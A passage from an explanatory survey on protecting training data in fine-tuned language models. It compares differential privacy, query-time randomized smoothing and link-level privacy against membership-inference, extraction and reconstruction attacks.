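The strongest attack also needs a second model fine-tuned on other records from the same private source, which few outsiders have. A weaker attack compares the fine-tuned target model with the public Pythia model instead. Its average AUC at ε = 8 was 0.51 on unlike data and 0.55 on similar data, compared with 0.88 and 0.97 without DP. DP therefore removed most of what this attack could detect, even with a large privacy budget.

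Marek and colleagues also planted secret strings in the fine-tuning data. At ε = 0.1, the average exposure was about 1.44 bits, which is what randomly ranked strings would have. LoRA and head tuning resisted extraction even without DP. None of these tests measured whether an attacker could recover a hidden attribute, but an attacker who can't link a planted string to its prompt would probably do no better at recovering a diagnosis.

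Fine-tuning with DP still improved the models at their task, with no noticeable loss on other text. How much they leaked at a given quality depended on the fine-tuning method. On computer code, at about the same perplexity, the attack had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. *SOFT* (2025) finds that combining LoRA with DP takes extra memory and does not balance privacy and usefulness well, though it proposes a rival method that replaces influential training texts with paraphrases.

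### A guarantee at query time

A developer can also add protection when the model answers queries instead of during training. *Robust Privacy* uses a method developed for classifiers that resist small changes to their input. The system adds random noise to many copies of each query, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the vote is clear enough, every input within a distance R of the query would, with high confidence, get the same label. Someone who sees only that label can't tell which of these inputs produced it.

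In one experiment, the attacker knows everything about a person except their age and sees that a model has labelled them high-risk. Without protection, the ages consistent with that label spanned a median of 23.5 years. The strongest protection widened this to 30 years but reduced the model's accuracy from 100 to 84 percent, a large loss for 6.5 more years of uncertainty. The method suits numerical attributes best. It protects a yes-or-no column only if the two values are closer together than R.

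*Robust Privacy* reports a better trade-off than DP-SGD against an attack that reconstructs a typical face for each person a recognition model was trained to identify. Its method cut the attack's success rate from 73 to 21 percent while the model stayed 98.4 percent accurate. DP-SGD cut the rate to 17 percent, but the model's accuracy fell to 61.7 percent. However, the DP-SGD models had privacy budgets between 3 million and 115 million, which amount to no guarantee, so the experiment only compares two ways of adding noise.

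This guarantee also does not limit what the weights store about a training record. For example, a classifier may have memorized that a certain noise frame goes with "cat". If the smoothed model still returns "cat" for that frame, it must also return "cat" for slightly altered copies, which would help an attacker who has only an approximate frame.

### Protecting only the link

Some data consist entirely of links, such as who bought what or which patient visited which hospital. *Privately Learning from Graphs with Applications in Finetuning Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines differential privacy for such data by comparing two sets of links that differ in one link, while the people and things stay the same.

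Ordinary DP-SGD fails here because models learn links by contrasting each real pair with false ones. Developers usually make the false pairs by mixing up the real pairs in the same batch, as in CLIP's training. Removing one real link can then change the error on every other pair in the batch, so limiting the effect of each pair does not limit the effect of the link. Yin and colleagues draw the false pairs at random from the full list of people and things. Each link then affects only one term of the error, so the usual calculation of ε works. They fine-tuned BERT and Llama 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets with ε of at most 10, and report that the models still learned to predict new links.

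This protects one link at a time, so a patient with many hospital visits has the same problem as one with many notes. *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees* (Huang and Yin, 2025) extends the guarantee to all the data about one person or thing, including its links. This is harder because one person can affect many training terms at once.

The definition of differential relational privacy that Bombari and colleagues proposed in 2022 is weaker than DP, since it only requires training to stay close to some factorized procedure. Any strictly private method already satisfies it. Training without a record depends on neither x nor y, so it counts as factorized, and DP keeps the real procedure within a factor of e^ε of training without the record. Selective DP on either part also suffices. But these methods lose as much accuracy as before. The definition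 would help only with a method that learns names and numbers freely and adds just enough noise to hide which belongs to which.

No training method designed for that definition seems to have appeared since 2022. The work on links comes closest. If the names and numbers in a phone list are public, the list is a set of links between them, and the method of Yin and colleagues hides each link without adding noise to protect the names or numbers themselves. The method doesn't cover ordinary text such as a doctor's note, where the two parts of a record are not separate items on a list.
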